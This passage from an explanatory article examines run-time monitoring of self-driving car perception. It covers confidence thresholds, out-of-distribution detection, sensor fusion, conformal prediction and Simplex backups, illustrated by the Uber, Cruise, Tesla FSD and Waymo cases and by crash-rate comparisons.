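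The July letter also mentions that a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA asked why. Even a monitor that detects fog perfectly is of little use if the driver doesn't notice the warning. NHTSA also questioned whether some of Tesla's public statements had led drivers to expect too much. In one of the posts it listed, Elon Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions".

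### Uber's changing labels

An older case shows how a perception system's outputs can go wrong over time. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The NTSB's 2019 report found that the car's sensors had first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was then about 110 metres away, travelling at about 44 mph, and could have stopped in about 28 metres.

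During those seconds, the software switched its label several times between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Each time, it discarded the object's previous positions, so it could not detect that Herzberg was steadily crossing the road. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing. With 1.2 seconds left, the software identified a collision course, but Uber had built in a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid reacting to false alarms. The safety driver, who was supposed to intervene, was looking at a phone.

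Perception, prediction, planning and a person all failed in this crash. Discarding the object's history did more harm than the wrong labels, but a single-frame test would have counted only the labels. A planner can avoid an unidentified object in the road if it has the object's position and motion.

### Confidence thresholds and false alarms

A run-time monitor can miss a bad inference or raise a false alarm over a good one. The simplest monitor flags any output whose confidence is below a threshold. Raising the threshold catches more errors but also causes more false alarms.

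Because network errors are rare, a monitor's false alarms can outnumber them. Suppose a network runs 10 times a second and is wrong once in 100,000 frames, or 0.36 times an hour. A monitor that catches 95% of the errors and flags 1% of the correct outputs would raise 360 false alarms an hour and about one real alarm every three hours, so only about one alarm in 1,050 would be real. Reducing false alarms to one an hour would mean flagging only one correct frame in 36,000, and raising the alarm threshold that far would usually make the monitor miss many more errors.

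Designers can instead wait for several suspicious frames in a row. If false alarms are independent, requiring three in a row reduces a 1% false-alarm rate to one in a million. But glare can also cause false alarms in consecutive frames, and waiting delays the response. Uber's one-second delay was a similar trade-off, and a car at 44 mph travels almost 20 metres in that time.

Confidence scores don't help when the detector misses an object, such as a pedestrian, because there is no box and so no score to check. Many errors also come with high confidence, including most of those that attackers cause.

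### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Other monitors test whether the input resembles the training data, regardless of the network's answer. They might measure how far the network's internal representation of an image is from those of the training images, or check for unusually large internal values. Outlier exposure, which trains a network to give low-confidence answers on unrelated pictures, makes unfamiliar inputs easier to detect.

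Researchers usually set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, which fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%, and then report the share of unfamiliar images that also pass. Shiyu Liang, Yixuan Li and R. Srikant (2017) tested a network trained on CIFAR-10 with pictures from TinyImageNet. A plain confidence threshold let through 34.7% of them, while their method, ODIN, let through 4.3%. ODIN softens the output probabilities and slightly changes each image to raise its top score, which tends to rise more for familiar images.

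Unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect when images are larger and classes more varied. For a network trained on ImageNet, Yiyou Sun, Chuan Guo and Yixuan Li (2021) found that relying on the network's confidence alone missed about 67% of unfamiliar pictures, averaged over four collections. Limiting unusually large internal values reduced this to about 31%. At 10 frames a second, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag 1,800 ordinary frames an hour, far too many for each to trigger braking.

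These tests use pictures from a different dataset, which are unfamiliar in a fairly clear-cut way. An overturned lorry is made of familiar parts on a familiar road, so the network's internal description of it may look ordinary to the monitor. Unfamiliarity and error overlap only partly, so the monitor can also flag a strange-looking image that the network gets right. An attacker who knows about the monitor can search for a change that fools both the monitor and the network, as researchers have done with many published detection methods.

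### Comparing sensors

A camera-only monitor has to judge whether an image is too poor to rely on from that image alone. It may be unable to tell an empty road in fog from a road where fog hides a car. Radar passes through fog fairly well and the sun doesn't blind it, so a radar echo from a lane that looks empty on camera is evidence that something is wrong. Tesla gave NHTSA a document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA has asked for everything related to it because it appears to bear on the limits of a camera-only system.

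When two sensors disagree, designers need a rule for choosing between them. Suppose a camera misses 1% of obstacles in ordinary light and 60% in low sun, and reports an obstacle in 0.1% of empty scenes. Suppose also that radar misses 5% of obstacles in any light and reports one in 1% of empty scenes, and that the two sensors fail independently.

| Rule | Obstacles missed, ordinary light | Obstacles missed, low sun | Phantoms in empty scenes |
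|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 1% | 60% | 0.1% |
| Brake if either sensor reports an obstacle | 0.05% | 3% | 1.1% |
| Brake only if both do | 6% | 62% | 0.001% |

Braking for either sensor cuts the misses twentyfold but produces 11 times as many phantoms as the camera alone. Radar also picks up bridges and metal signs, so engineers are tempted to ignore some of its detections, which brings back some of the misses. A rule that varies the response can do better, for instance by slowing gently when one sensor detects something and braking hard when both do.

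The figures in the table assume that the sensors fail independently, which may not hold in heavy rain. Adding a second sensor also doesn't prevent faults later in the processing. Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, but the school-bus fault arose in software that used their combined output.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers, and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. For a classifier, it works as follows:

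1. Collect 999 labelled images that the network did not train on.
2. For each, calculate s = 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label. A high s means a bad answer.
3. Sort the 999 values and take the 990th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new image, output every label whose own value of s is at or below the threshold.

The proof is a counting argument. If the new image comes from the same source as the 999, its value of s for the correct label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990, in which case the set includes the correct label. This holds even if the network is inaccurate, but the sets will then be large.

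If the output set is "pole or pedestrian", the planner can slow the car as it would for a pedestrian. The same method can add a safety margin to a distance estimate. If 990 of 999 measured errors were below 1.8 metres, the planner can treat every obstacle as 1.8 metres closer than reported.

But the 99% is an average over all images. In the earlier example of a million images, the guarantee allows 10,000 failures, so the set could exclude the right answer for all 1,000 overturned vehicles without breaking the guarantee. Engineers can calibrate each group separately, but they must know the groups and have enough examples of each. To guarantee 99.9% for overturned vehicles without including every possible label in the set, they need at least 999 labelled pictures of them. For a failure rate of one in a million, they would need at least 999,999.

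The guarantee also doesn't hold when the new images come from a different source, such as a foggy morning after calibration in clear weather. It doesn't cover attacks either, because an attacker doesn't choose images at random.

### Simpler backups

Another kind of check leaves the complex system in control and keeps a simple one ready to take over. Lui Sha set out this *Simplex* design in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). For a car, the backup might only brake while staying in its lane. Engineers can prove that such a backup is safe under stated conditions, provided it takes over early enough, even if they can prove nothing about the neural networks.

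If a car travels at speed v, the backup needs t seconds to act and the brakes slow the car at a rate a, the backup has to take over while the distance to a stationary obstacle is still more than

vt + v² / (2a)

At 20 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², this comes to 43 metres. The proof holds only if the perceived distance is right. If the perception system places the obstacle 10 metres too far away, the backup will take over at 33 metres and start braking half a second later at 23 metres, and the car will hit the obstacle. If the perception system misses the obstacle altogether, the backup never acts.

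Backups of this kind are therefore better suited to planning faults than to perception faults. A simple rule to stop for any flooded lane would have caught Waymo's April failure, because the car had detected the water. A rule to stay put while a stop arm is out would have caught the original school-bus fault, and Waymo's repair was similar. But such a rule would not have helped on 12 January if it had relied on the remote worker's "No".

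The simple action also has to be safe, and braking or pulling over sometimes isn't. In October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, which hit her too. According to Cruise's recall report, the software mistook the impact for a collision from the side and pulled over, as it normally did after one. The pedestrian was under the car, which dragged her about 20 feet.

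### Correcting the outputs

Some run-time methods try to repair a doubtful output instead of rejecting it. If recordings show that a detector places vehicles 5% too far away at night, software can shorten the distances. Similarly, a tracker can keep a pedestrian in place when the detector misses them for a frame or two. By contrast, Uber's software discarded an object's history when its label changed.

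Repairs of this kind can also preserve mistakes. A tracker that keeps objects when the detector loses them will also keep phantom objects, like the one that Kaul and colleagues found lasting 19 seconds. And a correction that uses only the detector's output can't recover what the output leaves out. If a detector reports "no objects" both for an empty road and for a road with a person lying on it, any rule applied to that report will treat the two roads alike. To tell them apart, the correction needs earlier frames, another sensor or the original image. If the correction is a trained network, it will have its own error set.

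### How the crash rates compare with human drivers

The incidents show that Waymo's cars have particular weaknesses, but not how dangerous the cars are overall. NPR reported that, by Waymo's figures, the cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates, and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians. In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), Peña gave an equivalent pedestrian figure of twelve times fewer. NPR added that analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers.

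Insurance claims offer a partly independent check, because people outside Waymo file them. In 2024, researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those expected of human drivers over the same distance. They counted 9 property damage claims where they expected 78, and 2 bodily injury claims where they expected 26. Allowing for chance, the true figure for injury claims is unlikely to be above about 7, which would still be over 70% fewer than expected. Waymo staff took part in the study, and the result depends on a fair choice of human drivers for comparison, though a moderately unfair choice would not explain a gap this wide.

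NHTSA noted in October 2025 that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles that July and was adding about two million a week. One hundred million miles is too few to show that a fleet has a lower death rate than human drivers. At the American rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of driving that far without a death.

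Cars can have a low injury rate and still have a persistent fault around school buses. The 12 citations came from about 14 million miles of driving, or one per 1.2 million miles, and none involved a collision, so they did not affect the injury figures. Those figures mostly reflect ordinary traffic, where the cars do well, just as a network's clean accuracy mostly reflects ordinary images.

Waymo's crash figures also reflect the whole service, including the remote workers and the company's decisions about where to drive. When Waymo keeps its cars away from roads likely to flood, or takes them off the freeways, its crash record stops including those conditions. The figures can't be applied to Tesla's FSD, which has different sensors and a human supervisor. In July 2026, NHTSA was still asking how many miles cars had driven with FSD.
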